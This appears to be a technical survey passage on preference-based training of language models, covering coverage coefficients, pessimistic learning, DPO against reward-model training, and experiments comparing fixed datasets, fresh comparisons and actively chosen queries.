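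The developer can also collect more comparisons after training. If the first round makes the best kind of response appear in one sample in 50, about one random pair in 25 will contain it, even without active selection. But if the model writes the best response only once in a million samples, sixteen candidates will include it for about one prompt in 62,500, and the paid crowd will probably never see it.

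### Coverage as a number

Researchers measure coverage with a concentrability coefficient. In its simplest form it is

$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\mu$ gives the probability of each output in the process that produced the data. In the example, a policy that always wrote the best kind of response would have a coefficient of $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$. The smallest possible value is 1, which occurs when the data come from the best policy itself, as *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

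If the best policy produces an output that the data source never does, the coefficient is infinite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that, in that case, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that produced the data. The proof concerns observed rewards, not comparisons, and assumes that a label on one output gives no information about another.

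Outputs of language models do have features in common. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, therefore measure coverage in terms of features, assuming as before that the score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features $\phi$:

$$\Lambda = \Big\| \Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))] - v\big) \Big\|, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top.$$

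Here $z_i$ is the difference in features between the two outputs of pair $i$, and $v$ is a reference point. The matrix $\Sigma$ is large in directions where the two outputs of a labelled pair often differed, so $\Lambda$ is large when the best outputs depend on features that differed little within the pairs.

The reference point $v$ is needed because comparisons reveal only differences. Take two responses with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The learner can't learn the weight of the first feature by comparing them, so without $v$ the coefficient would be infinite. But that weight can't affect the choice between the two responses, because both have the same value for the first feature. Setting $v = (1,0)$ removes that feature and brings the coefficient down to at most 1. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a reference policy for the same purpose, and *Sail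 into the Headwind* (2024) writes out that version for prompts and responses. The coefficient in that version compares the learner's error in estimating the gap between the best policy and the reference policy with its typical error on the labelled pairs.

### Why the learner has to be pessimistic

Consider three responses A, B and C with true scores of 1, 0 and −1. A dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of A with B and a single comparison of C with B. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the best fit to the data gives C the highest score that the model allows, because no other comparison includes C. A policy trained on the fitted scores then chooses C and loses 2 points relative to A. The expected loss is about 0.54, and another million comparisons of A with B would not reduce it.

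A paid crowd would usually correct this error. The policy would write C, raters would reject it, and its score would fall. Optimism is therefore often a reasonable way to explore when more answers are coming, although Li and Yan found exceptions. With a fixed dataset, no new answers correct the overestimate, and training pushes the policy towards C.

The remedy is to judge each policy by the lowest value that the data make plausible. The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues chooses the policy with the highest

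$$\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi(x))] - v\big)^\top \hat\theta \;-\; f \cdot \Big\|(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi(x))] - v\big)\Big\|,$$

which is the estimated value minus a margin of error. (The vector $\hat\theta$ holds the fitted weights, $f$ shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible.) C has a high estimate and an enormous margin, whereas A has an estimate of about 1 and a small margin, so the algorithm picks A. The margin is closely related to the uncertainty that Das and colleagues use to choose queries. A developer who can buy labels looks for pairs where it is large, and a developer who can't has to subtract it.

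Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a problem with four responses, the policy from the ordinary fit has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 however many comparisons of the wrong kind it uses, from two upward. The pessimistic policy's shortfall on the same problem shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. In general, the pessimistic shortfall is proportional to $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, up to a factor that depends on the largest possible gap between scores. No method can improve on this dependence on $\Lambda$, $d$ and $n$ across all problems with the same level of coverage. Doubling $\Lambda$ therefore requires four times as many comparisons for the same result.

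The guarantee also holds with any other policy in place of the best one. So if the dataset covers a decent policy but not the best, a pessimistic learner will end up about as good as the decent one.

All of this relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single score, so comparing a response with one familiar response is enough to predict how it compares with all the others. Real raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores fits those preferences. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that, for preferences in general, data covering only the best policy is not enough, even when the learner knows that the true preferences are one of only two possibilities. This is probably because, without a common score, the learner needs to see the best response compared with its actual rivals.

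Nobody can compute the exact margin for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model serves as a substitute, but it is a rough one. Suppose a policy puts 10% of its probability on a response that the starting model writes 22,000 times less often. The divergence is then only about 0.9, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.09 points. If the reward model overrates that response by one point, the policy gains 0.1 points, which is more than the penalty.

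### How much DPO and reward models need

DPO and reward-model training can start from the same fixed comparisons, but Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs broader coverage than reward-model training does. "Online" in their title means that the policy writes new responses during training for a reward model to score. No person labels these responses, so in the terms used here both methods learn from a fixed dataset.

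The counterexample has three responses, and the starting model writes only the first two. If the scores implied by the DPO policy are 0.01 too low for both, with $\beta = 0.1$, each gets $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90.5%, of its proper probability. The missing 9.5% goes to the third response, which no rater has seen and which may be gibberish. Because the two errors are equal, the difference between the first two scores is still correct, and the DPO loss is unchanged.

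Training against a reward model avoids this, because it computes the penalty on responses that the policy itself writes. If the policy starts writing the third response, that response shows up in the samples and incurs an infinite penalty. (Real language models give every text some tiny probability, so in practice the penalty would be large but finite.)

In the formal results, $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned score on responses from the starting model. The shortfall is at most proportional to

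$$C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for DPO} \qquad \text{and} \qquad C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for a reward model}.$$

Global coverage requires the starting model to cover every possible policy, while local coverage requires it to cover only those within a divergence of $2R'/\beta$. Here $R'$ is the largest score the reward model can give. The local constant is never larger than the global one.

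For language models, these bounds are better evidence about the direction of the difference than about its size. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{940}$ texts of 200 tokens, so some text has a probability below $10^{-940}$ and the global constant is at least $10^{940}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can also be extremely large, because a modest divergence allows exponentially large ratios.

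Taken literally, the theory would wrongly predict that DPO hardly ever works. Song and colleagues offer an explanation based on features. In their example, three responses have the features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, and the starting model writes each a third of the time. If the dataset compares only the first two responses and raters prefer the second response, DPO shifts weight from the first feature to the second. Once the odds of the second response over the first reach $e$ to 1, the three responses have probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. The preferred response is now less likely than at the start, and most of the probability has gone to the third response, which the dataset doesn't contain.

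That is a good outcome if the third response is the best. But if the second feature is warmth, the three responses might be a blunt answer, a kind one and a gushing one, and the same arithmetic makes the model gush. A fixed dataset with only blunt and kind answers can't distinguish these cases, but a single query about the gushing answer would provide some evidence.

Song and colleagues fixed part of DPO's weakness without new labels by adding a penalty computed on the policy's own unlabelled responses, a method they called HyPO. On Reddit summaries with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, against 44.4% for DPO's. Divergence from the starting model was 49 for HyPO and 69 for DPO. The extra samples keep the policy closer to the starting model, but they add no information about what people want.

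### Buying labels for a saved pool

A developer may have a closed pool of recorded behaviour but still be able to pay for labels on it, which is an intermediate case between a fixed dataset and a free choice of queries. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formalizes this problem, where the aim is to find a good policy from the pool with as few queries as possible. Zhao and Jun's setting, a pool of unlabelled pairs, is similar.

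Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, used it for simulated robots and mazes with a budget of ten queries per task. Their algorithm trains several reward functions on the answers so far, and for each one a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given point. It then picks the two recordings $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ that maximize

$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|.$$

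Suppose one value function rates the recordings 8 and 5, and another rates them 4 and 7. The first function's ratings differ from the second's by 4 and -2, so the result is $|4 - (-2)| = 6$. The pair is worth asking about because the functions disagree about which recording is better. If the second function gave 6 and 3, the result would be 0, since both functions would put the first recording ahead by 3. After the last answer, the algorithm scores the whole pool with the learned reward and trains a policy on it. The algorithm gives less weight to future reward where the value estimates vary most, which is another form of pessimism.

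The theoretical bound on the shortfall has two parts. Without logarithms and the length of the task, it is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa\, d}{K}}$$

for $N$ recordings and $K$ queries, where $C$ measures the pool's coverage, $d$ is the complexity of the reward function and $\kappa$ is the constant from the earlier bounds. More queries shrink only the second term. A developer with an unlimited budget for labels would still be stuck with the first.

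On ten robot-arm tasks, OPRIDE had an average normalized score of 65, compared with 57 for the best rival and 30 for a method that chose queries by disagreement between reward models. On six maze tasks the lead was smaller, 57 to 53. Yang and colleagues also trained policies with a reward of zero everywhere, which contains no information about the goal. These policies scored 57.5 on one pushing task, compared with 59.1 for OPRIDE with ten answered queries, but only 29 on a sweeping task, compared with 78.5. Offline training methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so when that behaviour is competent, the policy can do well almost regardless of the labels. A good score after ten queries is therefore not always due to the queries.

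### Adding new queries to old labels

A developer may instead have a fixed set of labelled comparisons and some money for new ones. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm, HPO, for this case. (HyPO, by Song and colleagues, has the same full name but is a different method.) In each round, HPO gets a label for a new pair, adds a sample of old pairs, and updates the policy with a version of DPO that encourages exploration.

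With linear features, both a learner with only $n$ old comparisons and one with only $n$ new ones face problems on which the shortfall is at least proportional to $\sqrt{d^2/n}$. HPO's shortfall after $T$ new queries is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \cdot d_{\text{hyb}}}{T}},$$

without constants, logarithms and a factor that grows exponentially with the largest total reward. Here $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is the number of directions in feature space that the old data cover poorly. If there are 100 features and the old data cover all but 10 directions well, HPO needs about a tenth as many new queries as it would with no useful old data. The old data don't have to include anything the best policy would write, because comparisons of mediocre responses also reveal what raters care about.

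Bose and colleagues conclude that HPO is provably better than either pure approach. The comparison is a little generous, because it compares a bound for HPO based on the old data's actual coverage with worst-case limits for the alternatives. In a simulation with 500 possible responses, 500 old comparisons and no human participants, HPO also did better than methods that used only new queries, even when the old comparisons counted toward its budget.

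Old labels have another problem that coverage doesn't measure, which is that the developer may not know how good the rater was. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, describe a rater's competence with two numbers. One, $\beta$, measures how deliberate the rater is (it is unrelated to the penalty strength above). The other, $\lambda$, measures how well the rater knows the true reward weights $\theta$. The rater prefers output $\tau_0$ to $\tau_1$ with probability

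$$\sigma\big(\beta\,\langle \phi(\tau_0) - \phi(\tau_1),\, \vartheta\rangle\big), \qquad \vartheta \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta,\, I/\lambda^2),$$

so $\vartheta$ is the rater's own, possibly mistaken, version of the weights. For a gap of 1 in the rater's own scores, a rater with $\beta = 1$ picks the favourite 73% of the time and one with $\beta = 5$ picks it 99.3% of the time. Repeating a question averages out carelessness, but a misinformed rater will keep giving the same wrong answer.

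The algorithm uses the old labels, weighted by competence, to form its initial beliefs. It then draws two plausible versions of the task from those beliefs, runs the best policy for each and requests a judgement of which result is better. On two standard simulated tasks, final-policy regret fell substantially as either measure of competence rose and as the old dataset grew. The algorithm needs both measures to benefit fully, and Agnihotri and colleagues give a procedure for estimating them. Estimating them will be harder for a developer who downloads a dataset with no record of who labelled it than for one who kept the raters' identities.

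Their regret bound shrinks exponentially with the size of the old dataset and has no separate term for coverage. A million comparisons of the same two outputs wouldn't reduce regret that quickly, so the bound is believable only where the old data cover the situations that matter.

Agnihotri and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, write that active learning with live preference data is infeasible because developers typically collect preferences in fixed batches and use them to train reward models. This is a remark rather than a survey finding, and their own algorithm updates after every answer. Still, it suggests that even developers who pay for labels are limited to a fixed dataset much of the time.

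### Who does the exploring

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues argue that using a fixed dataset merely "shifts the exploration and active learning challenges to the data collection phase". Someone still has to decide which outputs to label, and if they choose badly, no later algorithm can recover what is missing. For example, Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for which policies to sample, and everyone who has since trained on their comparisons has inherited those choices.

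Shifting exploration to the collector is still useful, because one careful collection can serve many later users who would otherwise each have to explore for themselves. Zhan and colleagues showed that the collector also doesn't need to wait for labels while exploring. Their method produces a good dataset, and its final training step uses that dataset exactly as one would use a fixed one.

The argument against relying on a fixed dataset grows stronger as models improve. Coverage depends on the policy a developer wants to reach as well as on the data, so the same comparisons can be adequate for one model and poor for its successor. Comparisons of a weak model's answers may show which of two clumsy explanations is less confusing, but training a much better model requires judgments about which of two clear explanations is more useful. The original collector could hardly have gathered those judgments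 when no model could yet write such explanations.

### When a fixed dataset is enough

If the best kind of response makes up one sample in ten instead of one in 1,000, 19% of random pairs contain it. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons then has about 1,900 such pairs, where the earlier one had 20, and further exploration would add much less. This is likely when the starting model is already good and the developer wants only to adjust its tone or format.

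Fixed datasets are also easier to obtain than new comparisons. Bose and colleagues, who argue for new queries, acknowledge that large sets of comparisons are often easy to get, while live collection requires frequent human answers, repeated updates and constant generation of new responses. Agnihotri and colleagues reused Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset with more than 500,000 examples and 35,000 distinct prompts, for an image-generation experiment. A small research group could not easily have commissioned that many judgments itself.

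A fixed dataset is easier to check as well, for the same reasons that led Ziegler and colleagues to give up label-by-label collection. Researchers can also train two methods on the same comparisons, which rules out different raters as the cause of any difference in results.

Developers can look for gaps in coverage without buying more labels, since $\Sigma$ depends only on the features of the pairs. They can train a policy on the fixed dataset, sample its responses and check whether they differ from the reference point in directions where the labelled pairs hardly vary. If they do, those responses are good candidates for the first new queries. The check is limited by the quality of the features, and it can't reveal better kinds of response that the policy never produces.

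## Experiments: fixed data against fresh comparisons

In theory, a policy trained on fixed comparisons falls short when those comparisons don't cover what it learns to write. To measure how much this matters in practice, researchers train two policies on equal amounts of data, one set fresher than the other. "Fresh" can mean that the policy learns from outputs it has just written, or that a rater gives new judgments of those outputs.

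Researchers call training "online" whether it uses fresh outputs or fresh human labels, but only fresh human labels require paying raters. A developer can fit a reward model to old comparisons and use it to judge the policy's new outputs, which takes only computing time. So an experiment showing that fresh outputs help doesn't show that hiring raters would help too.

### When the labels stop early

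Christiano and colleagues tested the timing of comparisons in 2017 with an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributed. Their full system collected comparisons throughout training. In the Atari games, for example, only the first 500 comparisons showed the behaviour of an untrained policy. In the ablation, the system collected all its comparisons at the start.

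A program rather than a person answered every query by choosing the clip with the higher true reward, so careless raters can't explain the result. The robot tasks used 700 labels and five runs per version. The Atari games used three runs per version and 5,500 labels, or 5,000 for the version that stopped collecting labels. In both versions the policy kept producing new behaviour and the reward model kept scoring it, so the experiment isolates the effect of fresh labels.

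The policies trained with only early labels did badly. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, probably because an untrained player constantly misses the ball and hardly ever scores, so its clips show a lot about losing points and very little about winning them. One later comparison of such a rally with a winning shot would have provided some of the missing information.

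Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should give feedback during training rather than all in advance. In their standard Atari setup, they also fitted the reward model only to the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a full run they had discarded all the labels on the untrained policy's behavior.

The ablation is a harsh test of fixed data, however, because the early labels were judgments of random button-pressing. A fixed dataset for a language model usually contains fluent answers, some of them good. When Ziegler and colleagues varied the timing of human labels for GPT-2 in 2019, fresh labels seemed to help with summaries but not with style. With 5,000 labels per model, raters split 50 to 50 between the models trained with and without fresh labels on positive tone, and 52 to 48 in favour of fresh labels on vivid description. For summaries, the researchers noticed that the model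 without fresh labels often got facts wrong.

### Anthropic's test with paid raters

Bai and colleagues first found that workers preferred the models trained with weekly updates, but those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To rule out these explanations, they ran a more careful test with human labels, training two 52-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of helpfulness data with identical settings.

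One model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of replies by the early models. The other learned from the same number of comparisons, a third of them on replies by the early models, a third on replies that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and a third on replies by the policies that Anthropic updated weekly. Workers compared the two models at various points in training and clearly preferred the one trained on the mixture.

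The likely reason is that the newer comparisons covered better replies. Bai and colleagues had noticed that their reward models were less reliable at high scores, where there was little data. It is harder to tell a good reply from a very good one than from a bad one. Even the final reward model, trained on all the comparisons, predicted workers' choices 74% of the time for the early models' replies but only 67% of the time for those of the updated policies.

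Reinforcement learning makes a model's replies more alike, so workers comparing replies from a trained policy see a narrower range. Anthropic partly avoided this by showing workers replies from several versions of the model at once.

As in the 2017 ablation, both policies wrote new outputs for a reward model to score. The two runs differed in which outputs people had judged, but their prompts also differed, because each run took most of its training prompts from its own comparisons. Changes in the workforce may also have improved the later labels. There was only one run of each kind, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

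Few experiments comparing fixed data with fresh comparisons have used people both to supply the labels and to judge the finished models, as those by Ziegler and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues did. Anyone repeating them would have to pay for two sets of labels and the evaluation, and would need several runs to separate the effect from chance. Most later researchers have used a model in place of the human raters.

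### The same labels with new outputs

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the other advantage by giving the policy fresh outputs but no new labels from the simulated rater. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used four public datasets: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and votes from Chatbot Arena. A model with 11 billion parameters, used in place of human raters, relabelled every pair and later judged the finished policies.

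The offline policy learned directly from the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, the researchers first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs to predict which of two outputs would win. The online policy then wrote new pairs and learned from the preference model's labels for them. Over 4,000 steps of 32 pairs each, it wrote 128,000 new pairs, none of which the simulated rater saw. Both policies used the same loss function, IPO, which is related to DPO but aims for a fixed gap between the two outputs in a pair instead of pushing them ever further apart.

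Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal divergence from the starting model. A policy typically improves as it moves away from that model and then gets worse, so comparing one that has moved a little with one that has moved too far would be a poor test of the methods.

At the same divergence, the online policies generally did better. Their best results were also higher on all four datasets, with the largest leads on summaries and helpfulness. The researchers tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training, so poor offline tuning is unlikely to explain the difference.

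The result is surprising because the preference model was trained only on the same pairs as the offline policy, so it added no new information about the simulated rater's preferences. Tang and colleagues therefore tested five possible explanations.

The online policy saw many more kinds of output, which might explain its advantage. To test this, the researchers saved all the pairs from an online run, with their labels, then shuffled them and trained an offline policy on the result. Without shuffling, the training would have reproduced the online run. The offline policy had the same outputs and labels as the online policy, but it did little better than before on most datasets. It came close to the online result only on the Arena data. Mild shuffling did no harm, and performance fell only when the order became much more random. A pair seems to be most useful when the policy is currently likely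 to write something similar.

Poor answers in the original datasets didn't explain the gap either. The researchers used the finished online policy to generate both answers in every pair, and the simulated rater labelled them. An offline policy trained on these much better answers barely improved on the starting model and remained far worse than the policy that generated its training data.

Changing the loss function had a larger effect. When the researchers replaced IPO with plain imitation of the winning answer, the online lead remained on two datasets but mostly disappeared on the Arena data, where the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. This suggests that data order matters mainly for losses that lower the probability of the losing answer as well as raise that of the winner, and that coverage explains more of the gap when the policy only imitates.

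The gap narrowed slowly as policies grew from 770 million parameters to 3 and 11 billion, and whether it would eventually close is unclear. Tang and colleagues didn't test the best models of the time, and even their largest is small by current standards.

### Better at judging pairs, worse at writing

The last explanation was that online training works better because its preference model predicts winners more accurately than an offline policy can. A DPO or IPO policy can also predict winners, by picking the output whose probability training has raised more, or lowered less. The preference models were more accurate, but accuracy at predicting winners was a poor predictor of the quality of a policy's outputs.

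The offline policies picked the right winner in 60 to 70% of the pairs in the fixed dataset, while the online policies did so in slightly under 50%, no better than guessing. Yet the online policies wrote better answers. Among the offline policies, accuracy also had little relation to answer quality.

The three-response example from Song and colleagues shows how this can happen. DPO ranked the labelled pair correctly but made both answers less likely, and the lost probability went to an answer nobody had labelled. Tang and colleagues saw something similar in every run, as the preferred answers in the dataset became less likely during training, most steeply for the offline policies.

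In online training, the responses that gain the displaced probability show up in the policy's next outputs, and the preference model can give them low scores if they are bad. Training on fixed data lacks this correction, so a developer who uses it should read the policy's answers, which could get worse even as its accuracy on held-out comparisons keeps rising.

Tang and colleagues also found a partial remedy that needs no online training. Offline policies did better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. The policy could then make a solid first improvement on its own answers. So a developer commissioning a fixed dataset should sample at least some of the answers from the model they intend to train.

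Fresh outputs alone help only for a while. As the online policy moved away from the original data, the preference model's predictions became less accurate, which partly explains why the policy's performance eventually fell. At that point the developer needs someone to judge the new outputs, and results from Christiano and colleagues and from Bai and colleagues suggest that those judgments are worth collecting.

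### When fixed data win

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), like several other papers, treats an online advantage as common but still gives reasons to work on fixed data. It makes this case mainly for methods that go beyond DPO, though some of the strongest evidence for fixed data comes from ordinary DPO.

In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five language models for two rounds each. In every round, a model learned either from answers that other models had written for UltraFeedback, a public dataset, or from its own new answers to the same prompts. A small model called PairRM labelled the answer pairs from both sources, so differences between labellers can't explain the results. PairRM also judged the new answers directly, as a paid rater would, so the fresh data had both advantages.

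The table gives each model's percentage win rate against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. The rates are corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Model | Start | Fixed | Fresh | Fixed, then fixed | Fixed, then fresh | Fresh, then fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 19.2 |
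| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Llama-3, already the strongest model, did much better with fresh data. Zephyr gained more from fixed data at first and more from fresh data later, and it did best with one round of fixed data followed by one round of fresh data. The three weakest models did better with fixed data, although the differences for Phi-2 and Pythia are small enough that some could be due to chance.

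The most natural explanation is that a weak model rarely writes a good answer, while the fixed dataset contains answers it can't yet write. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the same limit, noting that online preference training depends on what the learner produces.

Sun and colleagues add that weak models need variety more than quality. They tested this by training Zephyr on answers from Llama-3, which were better on average than the UltraFeedback answers but less varied. Before any UltraFeedback training, Zephyr gained 5.4 points from Llama-3's answers and 12.7 from UltraFeedback's. After a round of UltraFeedback training, it gained 8.6 points from Llama-3's answers and 3.0 from more UltraFeedback answers.

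They also propose a check that a developer can run before choosing between fixed and fresh data. For each prompt, the judge compares each of two new answers with each of two answers from the dataset. They recommend fresh data if the new answers win more than half the time. The new answers won 62% of the time for Llama-3 and 23% for Phi-2. For Zephyr, they won 40% of the time at the start and 66% after a round of training on fixed data, which matches the change in the table.

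The check isn't fully reliable. After a round of fresh data, Zephyr's new answers won 58% of the time, but a second round with fixed data still helped it more. When the researchers replaced DPO with another loss function, Llama-3's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% after it switched from fixed to fresh data. Still, a few hundred comparisons by paid raters would be a cheap way to find out whether to buy tens of thousands more.

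### What makes a fixed dataset good

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested whether the preferred or the rejected answer in a pair matters more. Performance consistently rose when they improved the preferred answers and kept the rejected ones the same, but hardly changed when they varied only the quality of the rejected answers.

Their analysis shows why. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of preferred answers in the dataset and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones. If the two answers in a pair are independent, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

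$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

DPO therefore favours answers that appear more often among the preferred than among the rejected. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the starting model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, and the best policy has the same distribution as the preferred answers. Training on a dataset with excellent preferred answers can then improve a weak model more than training on comparisons of its own answers.

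Pan and colleagues also analysed a simplified online method in which good preferred answers stay fixed and the policy supplies only new rejected ones. Training then effectively reduces to imitating the preferred answers, so fresh outputs add little if they are always the rejected ones.

This seems to contradict the results of Tang and colleagues, whose offline policies learned almost nothing from very good answers. The formula partly explains the difference, if IPO behaves similarly. The same finished policy wrote both answers in each of those pairs, so the preferred and rejected answers were probably similar. The ratio in the formula is then close to 1, and the policy stays near where it started.

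But Tang and colleagues also paired answers from a partly trained policy with answers from the finished one, and those pairs didn't work well either, despite their greater contrast. Distance from the starting model probably matters too. Both papers' results are compatible with using a dataset that pairs good answers with the starting model's own, which a developer can assemble without online training.

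### Buying labels for some of the fresh outputs

A developer can use fresh outputs without paying for a label on every one. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) propose one way to do this in *AERO*. The policy writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the best. The system sends a pair of answers to an outside judge if the votes are split, and the reward models label a pair themselves if they mostly agree.

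The policy trains on labels from both the reward models and the outside judge, but the reward models train only on the judge's labels. Training them on their own predictions would gradually reinforce their mistakes.

Singhal and colleagues compared this method with online DPO, which sends every new pair to the judge, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the same number of outside labels, up to 30,000, their method produced policies that beat the starting model more often than online DPO's did. Fresh outputs thus appear to remain useful even when the reward models label many of them, as long as people or another judge label the pairs on which the reward models disagree.

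The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the method also chooses its pairs differently and trains on more pairs per outside label. The comparison with the algorithm of Liu and colleagues is more informative, since that algorithm chooses pairs for the judge in nearly the same way. The new method was still ahead, by a smaller margin on Llama and a clear one on Qwen. But the outside judge was a reward model, and it was also used to determine which policies won. Human raters disagree, and an ensemble trained on their answers could agree confidently on a mistake, in which case the system would never send those pairs to a person.

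## Experiments: chosen queries against random ones

A developer who pays for new comparisons can send raters random pairs of outputs from the current policy, or choose the pairs that look most informative. Choosing pairs takes extra computation and can go wrong, so it is only worthwhile if it beats random sampling with the same number of queries. Christiano and colleagues tested the two methods against each other in 2017, and the results were discouraging for chosen queries.

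"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes a system that sent raters the pairs of clips on which three reward models disagreed most. An ablation compared this rule with choosing pairs at random, using a program instead of human raters to answer the queries. On some tasks, the system performed worse with the disagreement rule than with random pairs.

One weakness of the rule is that it uses only three reward models. If predictions are normally distributed, the typical error in a variance estimate from three models is about as large as the variance itself. The error falls to 47% with ten models, 32% with 20 and 14% with 100, the ensemble sizes that later researchers used. With three models, a rule that keeps the pairs with the highest estimates will therefore keep many whose estimates are high by chance. But chance alone would only make the rule as good as random choice.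 To do worse, it must also have favoured clips that were poor training material, perhaps odd behaviour that the policy was about to abandon.

### Choosing pairs for a model that stays fixed

Active selection did much better when Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues tried it on Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate answers to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two. They used the resulting labels to train a reward model but did not retrain Gemini Nano. The finished system wrote 100 answers to a new prompt and returned the one the reward model scored highest.

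A simulated rater based on the much larger Gemini Pro answered the queries. The researchers compared four rules:

- Passive sampling showed the rater two random answers.
- Boltzmann exploration favoured answers that a single reward model scored highly.
- Infomax showed the pair whose winner was most uncertain across an ensemble of ten reward models.
- Double Thompson sampling drew two reward models from the ensemble and showed the favourite of each. Liu and colleagues recommend this rule for live users.

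Double Thompson sampling did best, averaged over five runs. With about 3,000 queries, it matched the quality that passive sampling reached with 30,000. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the tested rules that ignored uncertainty, but it fell well short of double Thompson sampling.

The researchers followed one prompt to see how uncertainty estimates helped. The simulated rater preferred one answer to another 57.5% of the time. At some points during training, double Thompson sampling's reward model predicted the wrong favourite, but its margin of error still included the right one. The method therefore kept querying the rater, and the additional choices corrected the prediction. Boltzmann exploration, which had no margin of error, ended with the wrong favourite.

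Infomax started very well and later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues think it used queries on answers that could never be the best, for example to refine the score of an answer that earlier labels had already shown to be poor.

The tenfold saving probably comes partly from a weak random baseline. Because Gemini Nano never improved, random pairs always came from its ordinary output, whereas the finished system had to choose among its best answers. A random pair has only a 10% chance of including one of the top five answers out of 100. Double Thompson sampling shows such answers far more often, so its reward model learns about the answers it will later have to rank. When a developer retrains the policy as labels arrive, random pairs improve along with the policy's output, so random selection should be harder to beat.

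### Choosing pairs while the model learns

Liu and colleagues ran that harder test by training three Pythia language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. Each run had a budget of 50,000 queries, and they repeated every experiment three times. The model wrote 20 candidate summaries of each post. They used an ensemble of 20 small networks to guide the choice of pair and a public reward model with 8 billion parameters to answer the queries.

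Their method beat online training on random pairs at all three sizes and with three different loss functions. With DPO, it reached the same win rates with two to five times fewer queries.

Some of this saving came from the ensemble's own labels rather than from selection. After the first 1,000 labels, the ensemble labelled about 30% of the training pairs, and these didn't count as queries. If its labels were as good as the simulated rater's, they alone would cut the number of queries by a factor of $1/0.7 \approx 1.4$. Without the ensemble's labels, the 1-billion-parameter model still beat the version trained on random pairs, so selection did contribute.

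They then compared three selection rules on the smallest model. During training, the live-user rule gave the best summaries, and the pure uncertainty rule, which chose both summaries for uncertainty, gave the worst. The crowd rule produced the best final model, followed by the pure uncertainty rule and then the live-user rule. The theory of cumulative and final-policy regret predicts this difference in rankings.

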